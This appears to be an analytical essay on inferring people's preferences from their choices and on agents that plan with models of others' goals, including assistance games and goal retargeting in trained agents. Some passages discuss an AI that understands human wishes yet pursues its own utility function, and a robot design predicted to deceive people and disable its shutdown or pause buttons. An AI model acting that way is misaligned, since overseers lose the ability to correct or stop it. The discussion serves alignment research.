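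This part is a conjecture and may be wrong. An explanation can contain more information than the behaviour it explains and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. For example, a program that computes a million digits of pi is far shorter than a list of those digits, even though it also specifies a method for computing them. If the housemate's brain contains something like tastes and a planner, a description of these may be the shortest way to generate her choices.

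Even then, simplicity would only slightly favour the natural explanation over its mirror image, in which she has the opposite tastes and always picks what she likes least. The mirror image takes only two extra minus signs to write. Suppose these add two bits to the program, and each bit halves an explanation's initial probability. If these are the only two candidates, the mirror image has a probability of 0.2, and a thousand more purchases won't change that. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories always make the same predictions, the remaining uncertainty between them doesn't matter for prediction. It does matter to the man, because he should bring liquorice if the natural explanation is right and anything else if the mirror image is.

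### Ambiguity when people choose perfectly

Even if he knew that she always chose what was best for her, her choices wouldn't determine a unique utility function. The scale's arbitrary zero and unit do no harm here, because changing them leaves her ranking the same. Choices that involve several steps allow more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited observation. One change that never affects the best policy moves reward between steps:

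R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before action a, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Φ can assign any number to each situation, except that it must assign 0 once the task has ended.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at the shop and 0 at home. The table shows two reward functions related by this formula.

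| | Original reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the shop | −2 | 7 |
| Getting liquorice there | 9 | −1 |
| Getting chocolate there | 3 | −7 |
| Whole trip for liquorice | −2 + 0.9 × 9 = 6.1 | 7 + 0.9 × (−1) = 6.1 |
| Whole trip for chocolate | −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7 | 7 + 0.9 × (−7) = 0.7 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |

Under the original rewards, she dislikes walking and loves liquorice, while under the shifted ones she loves the walk and slightly dislikes liquorice. She makes the same choices under both, and if she sometimes makes mistakes, she makes them equally often.

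Skalse and colleagues find that most ambiguity of this kind is harmless to someone who only wants to choose well in the same surroundings. But when the man does the shopping, the surroundings change, because she no longer has to walk. Her past trips don't reveal how much she values liquorice when someone brings it to her, and if he carries over the −1, he won't bring her any. Watching her in varied surroundings would help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the observed surroundings differ enough, what an observer learns will transfer to new ones, even if the exact rewards remain unknown.

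Different combinations of beliefs and tastes can also explain the same choice. Suppose she pays for a lucky dip that might contain liquorice. She may rate liquorice 8 and give it a 50 per cent chance, or rate it 5 and give it an 80 per cent chance. Its expected utility is 4 either way. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) shows that fixing the zero and the unit of the utility scale doesn't remove this ambiguity, so choices under uncertainty give little information about beliefs and utilities separately. Seeing her choose when she knows what she will get would help, though not with the perverse housemate, who fits every observation in any surroundings.

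### Assuming that people choose reasonably well

The usual remedy is to assume that people mostly choose what they prefer, with occasional random slips. This rules out the perverse housemate. It also makes the housemate who wants nothing unlikely, because she would choose at random and have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking liquorice over chocolate ten times in a row.

With this assumption, slips even help the man work out how strong her preference is. If he knows that β is 1 and sees her take liquorice 73 per cent of the time, he can infer that she prefers it by 1 point. If she never slipped, she would take it every time whether she preferred it by 1 point or 9. Skalse and colleagues warn that this works only if slips follow the assumed rule precisely.

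The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose she buys chocolate nine times in ten only because it is next to the till. With β at 1, an observer who ignores the till will conclude that she prefers chocolate by about 2.2 points, and each further visit will make him more confident. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the computer scientist Rohin Shah explains that a model of this kind treats a systematic mistake as something the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about manipulative advertising, which can lead a system to infer from the resulting sales that people like the product.

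Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes that people make only random mistakes has no reason to favour this explanation over the opposite one, that the student wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work.

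### Allowing for particular mistakes

An observer who knows which mistakes people tend to make can include them in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started, and if she preferred the café, she should have kept walking.

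Her behaviour makes sense if she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café 11, and the nearer doughnut shop is 2 steps away, the further one 3 and the café 4. At the start, the nearer doughnut is worth 6/3 = 2 and the café 11/5 = 2.2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the further doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, now one step away, is worth 11/2 = 5.5, so she goes in for the doughnut. Another character, Beth, has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnuts. Beth could also have taken that route because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

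Evans and colleagues tested whether their model's inferences about such cases match people's. When a character had chosen doughnuts twice and the café once, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 per cent agreed, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion could be evenly split. People's explanations were clearer evidence. The 120 people who had seen the character choose the café before and knew she wasn't misinformed favoured the explanations that she had given in to temptation or avoided it.

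These results show that the model's conclusions resemble people's judgements, but not that those judgements are correct. The judgements can't be checked against the character's real tastes, because the character is a figure on a grid and has none. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for further work. They also treat the preference for the café as real and the temptation of the doughnut as a bias. Most people would agree, but this is an assumption, since Alice would behave the same way if her impulse at the door were her real preference.

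The approach works badly if the observer assumes the wrong kind of mistake. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who attributed the student's late nights to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and that an assistant that believed this might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again. Leaving out a motive can be just as misleading. According to *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), if an observer's model has no term for altruism, a person's concern for others will look like a dislike of inequality.

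When the observer knows what kind of mistake a person makes, the mistake can reveal more about her preferences than a perfect choice would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steers away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. An optimist risks the hole to reach the reward she values more, which reveals her preference.

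### Learning the mistakes from data

An observer could try to learn which mistakes an agent makes instead of choosing in advance which ones to allow for. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some agents chose perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a short way ahead or misjudged risks, and each type had a version that also chose noisily. The researchers used a neural network to model the agent's planning, and adjusted the network and the estimated rewards until together they reproduced the agent's moves.

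They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar surroundings. An agent who consistently seeks the worst outcome also fits this assumption, so they tried two ways of adding information. In one, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, they gave it no true rewards but first trained it to plan perfectly, so that it would begin by modelling the agent as choosing well. The table shows the results for an agent like Alice, who gives in to temptation without foreseeing it.

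| Assumption about the agent | Reward from acting on the inferred preferences, as a share of the maximum | Moves predicted correctly after the walls changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses perfectly | 86% | 60% |
| Chooses noisily but without bias | 74% | 59% |
| Has known rewards in some grids | 91% | 59% |
| Chooses nearly perfectly, with errors to learn | 88% | 62% |
| Only plans in the same way in similar grids | 3% | 71% |

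The method in the last row was the best at predicting the agent's moves but by far the worst at inferring what the agent wanted, so someone who judged the methods only by their predictions would have chosen the wrong one. Its result was 3 per cent for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with any of them.

Averaged over the twelve kinds of agent, the two methods that used extra information to learn the agent's mistakes earned 90 and 86 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 80 per cent for assuming noisy choice and 67 per cent for assuming perfect choice. But the neural network planned imprecisely. When the agent chose perfectly, an exact planning algorithm that assumed perfect choice earned 98 per cent, about 11 points more than the method that learned from known rewards. The same algorithm earned only 9 per cent when an otherwise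 unbiased agent chose noisily.

The extra information is harder to get from real people. To know what the housemate wants in some situations, the man must already have worked out how her behaviour there reflects her preferences. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets double the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. This fixes the scale only if she wants to win. People may also make different mistakes in different activities, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so how she buys snacks may reveal little about how she would choose a flat.

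### Relying on minds being alike

People interpret one another without thousands of examples. In his online essay *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong describes someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face. Almost everyone, including the person doing it, would say that this person is angry. Armstrong thinks people agree because they judge one another with the same mental machinery, which they also tend to use to judge themselves. Given this agreement, he proposes assuming that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence of the other's actual preferences and rationality. He and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them.

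Simulation theory suggests how the man might make this assumption without noticing. He would be using his own planner in place of hers, so it would never occur to him that she might be trying to avoid liquorice.

This could also explain why the natural explanation feels simple even if a program for it would be long. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong notes that "Thor is angry" feels like a simple explanation of thunder but is much more complex than electromagnetism. It feels simple only to someone who already has the mental machinery for understanding anger.

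In the same essay, Armstrong calls a person's preferences an interpretation that people adopt for a purpose, and denies that they are a fact about the world. His proof with Mindermann doesn't require this conclusion, because it is about behaviour, and there may be further facts about how a brain produces that behaviour. In their paper's example, a poker player calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Following her reasoning step by step could reveal which it was, but only to someone who knew which steps represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence, and a brain scan would raise the same difficulty.

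Shared assumptions work less well when minds differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. An observer may have too little in common with other kinds of agent for such assumptions to help. A moth circling a lamp may want the light, or the lamp may have disrupted its steering, and a person can't tell which by imagining what they would want. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with fixed preferences can value the same action differently depending on how it plans and how it expects a partner to respond. Human habits may be a poor guide to how a language model plans or what it expects of a partner.

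### What successful shopping shows

If a man regularly brings home the snack his housemate would have picked, he can predict her choices. That is all he needs to choose for her, because she would have picked liquorice whether she wanted it, wanted to avoid it or was following a habit. But a surrogate who correctly predicted every choice a patient would make could still be wrong about which of those choices were mistakes.

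The distinction matters when he tries to do more than copy her choices. To leave the contaminated bag on the shelf, he has to see that buying it would be a mistake. If she keeps buying chocolate at the till, he has to decide whether she likes it or is giving in to temptation. To judge whether his walk is worthwhile, he needs to know how much better off the snack would make her, and if she were perverse, it would make her worse off. Her thanks give him some feedback, but he has to assume that she isn't perverse to take them as a sign that she got what she wanted.

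His success counts against many wrong ideas about how she chooses, because they would lead to bad predictions when the shop runs out of liquorice or changes its prices. It also suggests that the two are similar enough for his own way of choosing to be a useful guide to hers. But he could have used his own way of choosing as a guide without ever watching her shop, so his success doesn't show that he could have learned how she chooses by watching her.

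## Agents that plan with their own utility function and a model of another's

A model of someone's preferences is useful even to a person who doesn't want to satisfy them. Suppose two housemates, A and B, share a small kitchen. A gets 4 from cooking alone at eight o'clock, 3 from cooking alone at seven, and 0 if they cook at the same time. B gets 3 from cooking at seven and 1 from cooking at eight, whatever A does, so she cooks at seven.

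| How A plans | When he expects B to cook | When he cooks | What he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts B from his own preferences, then chooses by his own | Eight | Seven | 0 |
| Predicts B from her preferences, then chooses by hers | Seven | Seven | 0 |
| Predicts B from her preferences, then chooses by his own | Seven | Eight | 4 |

A can choose without being certain which time she prefers. If p is the probability that she prefers seven, cooking at eight is worth 4p to him and cooking at seven is worth 3(1 − p), so eight is better when p is above three sevenths. If he anchors on his own ratings and adjusts towards hers, he has to adjust by more than a third of the difference to predict her preference correctly.

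B gets 3 in every row, so how much A cares about her doesn't affect his choice. He needs to know her preferences only to work out when the kitchen will be free.

### Beliefs about what the other believes

Suppose instead that B also gets 0 when they both cook at the same time. Now she has to predict A too. If she expects him to cook at eight, she cooks at seven, and they get 4 and 3. But if she has heard that A always assumes other people share his tastes, she expects him to cook at seven, so she cooks at eight. If A realises this, he should cook at seven after all, and they get 3 and 1. Their preferences are the same in both cases, and only their beliefs about each other differ.

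In both cases, neither of them could do better by being the only one to change time. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) give games like this as a reason not to plan by looking for equilibria. A game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, and an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if the others depart from it. The two propose that each agent instead predict the others as well as it can and choose its own best response.

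Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi start from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard description of one agent planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and their effects, what the agent can observe, and its rewards. The agent assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities as it observes more. In an *interactive* POMDP, each possible state also includes a model of the other agent. Some of these models are simple, such as "acts at random". Others, called intentional models, consist of the other agent's beliefs, abilities and reward function, together with the assumption that it chooses rationally.

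In the cooking game, A's expected utility from cooking at time a is

EU(a) = Σ P(m) × P(b | m) × U_A(a, b)

where the sum runs over the possible models m of B and the times b at which she might cook. B's utility function is part of m, so it affects only the prediction P(b | m). A scores the results with his own utility function, U_A. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) adds that an agent's preferences may also concern the other agent's model, though usually only the physical world matters to it. A could therefore value B's being pleased, as in interdependent utility, but nothing in the framework requires him to.

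Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a game with two doors to show what a planner loses without a model of the other agent. Opening the door with the prize is worth 10, opening the door with the tiger is worth −100, and listening is worth −1. Listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. After two growls from the same side, an agent playing alone is 97 per cent sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth 6.7 on average. If a second player opens a door on one turn in five, which reshuffles the tiger and the prize, an agent that treats these openings as random noise can be only 95 per cent sure after two growls, and opening is worth 4.8 on average. If the agent knew that the second player also waits for two growls before opening a door, it could ignore the risk of an early reshuffle and stay 97 per cent sure.

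This accuracy requires a lot of calculation. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) describes the reasoning in levels. At level 1, A models what B wants and believes about the world. At level 2, A also models what B believes about A's wants and beliefs, and so on. To interpret B's behaviour at any level, A has to work out how B would plan, and to plan, B has to interpret A. If A considers five possible models at each of three levels, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations to work through. With no limit on the nesting, agents can in general compute only approximate solutions, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define a version that stops at a chosen level.

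### Two sets of preferences in one agent

More recent planners also keep the two sets of preferences explicitly separate. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025), an agent picks actions that should lead to observations it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. It uses the other agent's preferences to predict that agent's moves, and its own to evaluate the situations those moves would lead to.

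In one simulation by Pitliya and colleagues, two agents start in opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and have to swap places. The shortest route for each goes through the centre, but if they meet there, they are stuck permanently. Two planners with no model of each other met in the centre and got stuck. When one had a model of the other, it went round the centre, because a collision would have kept it from the corner it was trying to reach. It had been given no preference for avoiding collisions or for helping. In another simulation, both agents knew where to find one apple. Without models of each other, both went for it and only one ate. With a model, one agent searched elsewhere, and both ate.

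The simulations show that the method can work, but not how often, because Pitliya and colleagues report no averages over repeated runs. They also told the planner what the other agent wanted, so it didn't have to infer the other agent's preferences. In the swapping task, the comparison planners assumed that the other agent would move at random, which is a particularly bad model of an agent heading for a corner. Only one agent in each pair could model the other, so the simulations don't test what happens when both step aside.

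An agent could infer another's goal by simulation. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite Gordon's simulation theory as an inspiration and build an artificial version of it. Each agent has a neural network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its current guess about the other player's goal, and produces an action. When the other player moves, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess to make the observed move more likely. In effect, it works out what goal would have led it to make the same move. The agent uses one planner for both players but keeps their goals as separate inputs.

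Raileanu and colleagues tested this in three games. In a cooperative game, each player had a secret colour and they gathered coins in three colours. Their shared reward was the sum of the squares of the number of coins collected in each player's colour, minus the square of the number collected in the third colour. With four coins of each colour, taking all twelve would score 16 + 16 − 16 = 16, while leaving the third colour would score 32. Agents that inferred their partner's goal collected more coins in the partner's colour than in the third colour. Agents that only learned to predict their partner's moves were right about half the time, but still collected as many coins in the third colour as in their partner's.

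The agents ended up with the correct goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes, depending on the game. Their advantage was smaller in a game where one player had to hold a door open for the other, because each agent had to learn both roles before it could use its own network to interpret its partner. The method also assumes that the other player is like the agent itself. Raileanu and colleagues list cases where the players differ as future work.

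An agent can avoid that assumption if it has better information. *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (2019) describes an agent with two learning modules. One learns from the opponent's rewards to predict what the opponent will do, and the other learns from the agent's own rewards how to respond. The first module is closer to an explicit model of the opponent, since its predictions don't come from the agent's own way of choosing. But the agent has to see its opponent's rewards, and the man buying liquorice can see only what his housemate does.

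### Knowing what someone wants without caring

Raileanu and colleagues also tested their method from the coin game in a competitive game, where two players needed some of the same scarce ingredients and only one could complete its recipe. Agents that inferred their opponent's goal won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against agents that didn't. This time, a better understanding of the other player's goal helped them to block it.

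An AI system could understand what people want and still have no reason to do it. This is the usual reply to the common hope that any system intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand what people want, and would therefore do it. Suppose a system has a utility function U and an accurate model of people's utility function, V. It chooses actions that score well on U, and its knowledge of V affects the choice only where people's reactions make a difference to U, for instance because they might switch it off. It may know that its designers would be horrified by its plan and would have written U differently if they had foreseen it, but it has no reason to act on that knowledge unless U gives weight to what they want.

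The designers might try to get round this by telling the system to adopt V once it is clever enough to work out what V is. This works only if the system is already disposed to follow the instruction and the instruction identifies V well enough to lead to the right function. The designers have to get this right before the system exists, so they can't leave it to the system.

The argument is most convincing for a system whose programmers wrote its utility function by hand. Developers instead train a language model on human writing and then on examples and ratings of good behaviour, so what it learns about people's wishes may influence its behaviour from the start. The argument therefore can't show that a language model is likely to be dangerous, but it does show that one can't infer good intentions from good understanding, just as one couldn't with the hired shopper or the housemate with a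 grudge.

### Making the other's utility the objective

Assistance games deal with the problem by giving both players the same objective. One player, usually called the human, knows the objective. The other, the assistant, is rewarded according to that objective but has to find out what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits the idea to Fern and colleagues. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues brought it to AI alignment in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

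Formally, the game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a set Θ of possible objectives. The human's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, given the true objective θ. The assistant's policy can't depend on θ directly, only on what the assistant has observed. Both players want to maximise the same expected total of discounted rewards. In the liquorice errand, the assistant has no snack ratings of its own and cares only about hers.

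This differs from watching someone and then helping, because the human also wants the assistant to learn. Suppose a woman wants either curry or pasta, and her assistant thinks the two are equally likely. She acts first, and can either chop onions, which is worth 2 whichever dish she wants, or fetch rice, which is worth 1 if she wants curry and 0 if she wants pasta. The assistant then starts one of the dishes, which is worth 6 if it is the one she wants and 0 otherwise.

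If nobody were watching, she would always chop onions. The assistant would learn nothing from that, and they would get 2 + 3 = 5 on average. But if she fetches rice when she wants curry and chops onions only when she wants pasta, the assistant always knows what to cook. They get 1 + 6 = 7 for curry and 2 + 6 = 8 for pasta, or 7.5 on average. When she wants curry, she does the slightly less useful job because it tells the assistant what she wants.

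This works only if the assistant understands what she is doing. If it assumed that she was acting as if unobserved and making random slips, with β = 1, it would be only 69 per cent sure that she wanted curry after seeing her fetch rice. After seeing her chop onions, it would think pasta slightly more likely, even if she chopped them every night. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

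The example has two possible objectives, but real assistants face many more. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰, the number of ways to fill 400 places with one of ten items each. An assistant can't go through them one at a time, and the paper's aim is to make the method work at that scale. An objective can be any information that describes the task, such as a set of tests that a programming assistant's finished program has to pass.

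Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study what is possible when the two players meet again and again. In each round, the human sees some hidden fact about the world, such as which dish she wants, and the assistant sees only what she does. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with what the best joint policy would have earned. They give learning algorithms for both players that run in a reasonable time and guarantee a total of at least

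(1 − 1/e) × best total − shortfall

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. After T rounds, the shortfall grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the shortfall per round shrinks as T to the power −1/4. To halve it, the pair need sixteen times as many rounds. In the long run they get at least 63 per cent of the best possible reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. These are worst-case results, and a pair with an easy problem, like the curry and the pasta, can do much better.

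An assistance game specifies whose preferences the assistant serves, but its designers still have to supply the list of possible objectives and a model of how the human acts. If the human wants something that isn't on the list, the assistant will never discover it. The assistant also can't learn from her behaviour alone how her choices reflect what she wants.

### Whether a goal is a replaceable part

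Someone who has a capable agent with the wrong goal might hope to change only the goal. This would be easy if the agent's planner were separate from its utility function, just as the man can use the same knowledge of the shop whoever the snack is for. In 2022, John Wentworth proposed doing this to trained AI systems and called it "retargeting the search". If a system contains a general-purpose search for good plans, aimed at a goal it represents internally, people might find that representation and replace it with what they want.

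*Searching for Goals* tried this on a small scale. It trained a neural network with about 5 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters. It then looked for signs that the network represented its current goal. Simple statistical tools called linear probes could predict likely goals from the network's internal activity, but they did as well using only what the network could see on the screen. Altering the activity along the directions the probes had found didn't make the network pursue different goals.

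The conclusion that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals goes further than the probe results support. If the screen usually makes it obvious what to do next, probes will do well on the screen alone, whether or not the agent also represents a goal. The failure to redirect the agent is better evidence, but it rules out only the kind of representation these probes can find.

Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make it as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

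The researchers think the agent has reflexes tied to specific goals, rather than the replaceable goal this result seems to show, and that training on coal, for example, strengthens whatever makes it gather coal when coal is nearby. Each set of weights served one goal, and they found no common component that they could point at any goal they liked. The small number of weights is less striking than it seems, because the penalty favoured changes concentrated in a few places.

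The agents that Raileanu and colleagues built received their goal as an input and had trained with many different goals, so anyone could replace it. The Craftax agent had always trained with the same rewards. Whether an agent's goal is separable may depend on its training, in which case a failure on one small agent is weak evidence about others. *Searching for Goals* mentions earlier work that found long-range planning inside a trained agent, but in a game that offered no way to test retargeting. It also suggests that language models may be easier to redirect, since their training text covers nearly any goal one might choose.

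### Language models acting on instructed preferences

People usually redirect a language model by telling it what to value. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, tests how far the model's choices then follow those instructions. Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) received written descriptions of 24 sets of priorities and played three games with a scripted partner.

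In one of the games, each player has 10 tokens a round and can contribute some to a common project. A contributed token might return 0.6 to the contributor and give 0.8 to the partner. The researchers value the two players' payoffs, X for the model and Y for its partner, as

(1 − a)X + aY

with further terms for inequality and for the environment. The weight w from the liquorice errand corresponds to a / (1 − a). With these returns, a contribution lowers X by 0.4 and raises Y by 0.8, so a player with no other concerns should contribute in a single round if a is above one third, which is the same as w above 0.5.

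In a longer game, a player that cares more than this may still contribute nothing because it plans badly. The researchers therefore estimated preferences together with five features of the decision process: how reliably the model picks the better option, how much it discounts later results, how often it looks only one step ahead, how inclined it is to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. Models fitted this way predicted new choices better than models that assumed perfect planning. The researchers acknowledge that different combinations of preferences and errors may explain the same choices.

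Without instructions, the three language models weighted their partner's payoff about as heavily as their own in a set of fifteen separate choice tests, but in the games the inferred weight on the partner was close to zero. The difference persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sighted planning can't be the whole explanation.

Models told to care only about their own payoff had an average a of 0.05 in the games, and those told to care only about their partner's had 0.93. Models responded less to finer distinctions in the instructions. Their average weight on material payoffs was 0.47 when the instructions called for a third and 0.48 when they called for a half.

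If a model's own preferences influence the choices it makes on someone else's instructions, those choices should depart from the instructions towards what the model prefers without them. The weights on the environment fit this pattern. Without instructions, the models gave the environment a high weight in the separate tests and almost none in a game about sharing a limited resource. When told to care only about the environment, they gave it an average weight of 0.42 in that game instead of 1. When told to give it no weight, they still gave it 0.21 in the separate tests, compared with 0.03 in the games.

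But the study wasn't designed to detect leakage, and the numbers have other explanations. The weight on the environment can't be below 0 or above 1, so any error at those extremes will look like a pull towards the middle. In the resource game, taking less can both increase a player's own earnings and protect the resource, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. The instructions also described what to value rather than a particular user with her own tastes. A better test would give the same instructions to models that have different preferences when uninstructed, and check whether each one errs towards its own preferences.

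### Agents that nobody can observe

An agent can't infer another's utility function from behaviour if it will never see anything the other does. Caspar Oesterheld has argued that two agents in this position can still have reason to serve each other's values if they reason in similar ways. Suppose each can do work worth 3 by its own values or work worth 5 by the other's. An agent that expects the other to make the same choice it does can expect 5 from helping and 3 from not helping.

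To help, each agent needs a model of the other's utility function without having observed the other. It has to rely on what agents of that kind tend to want, given how evolution or training might have shaped them. If each guesses correctly with probability q, and wrong guesses are worth nothing, mutual help is worth 5q, which is better than working for oneself only when q is above 0.6.

The argument also depends on the disputed claim in decision theory that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, even though it can't influence that agent. Someone who rejects this claim will point out that working for oneself adds 3 whatever the other agent does. If a purely self-interested agent accepts the claim, knowing the other's preferences gives it a motive to serve them, which A doesn't have in the cooking game.

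### Helping without a model of preferences

One can also help someone without guessing what she wants, by increasing what she is able to achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for a robot that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals. They prefer this because goals change and because behaviour doesn't identify them. The robot considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, and for each goal g estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve it if she tried. Her power, in bits, is

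W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where ζ is a number above 1 that makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham use ζ = 2 in their experiment.

If the man brings home only liquorice, his housemate can get only one of the two snacks, so the sum is 1 and her power is 0 bits. If he brings liquorice and chocolate, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If a machine offered four snacks but delivered the chosen one only half the time, and otherwise nothing, the snacks would contribute 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the sum, so two reliable options give her more power than four unreliable ones. With several people, the robot gives extra weight to those with the least power. If someone has only two options, it won't take one away to give any number of extra options to a person who already has two or more.

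Heitzig and Potham tested this on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from her goal, which the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. They also derived what such a robot would do in other situations. It would limit the options it offers to someone who chooses unreliably, to about six if her β is 2 and ζ is 2. In a simple model where people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, it would ask for confirmation twice before obeying.

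Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more overall. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It might also disable a pause button if it considered itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

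The robot also assumes more about her preferences than it seems to. With ζ = 1 and a single choice, the option that maximises her power is the one that would give the best chance of success to a person equally likely to have any goal on the list. The robot is then in effect using a model of her in which every goal is equally probable, and it never updates that model. Suppose it can open either a door to four rooms that she has never wanted to enter or a door to the one room she visits every day. It opens the first, whereas a helper with even a rough model of her preferences would open the second.

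The method gives even less guidance when the person can't choose. If a patient is unconscious and her doctor can bring about any of several outcomes with certainty, each one leaves her with 0 bits of power at that moment. A robot using the method could prefer an outcome that might restore her ability to choose. If none would, it has no basis for deciding among them, though a surrogate who knew what she wanted would have one.
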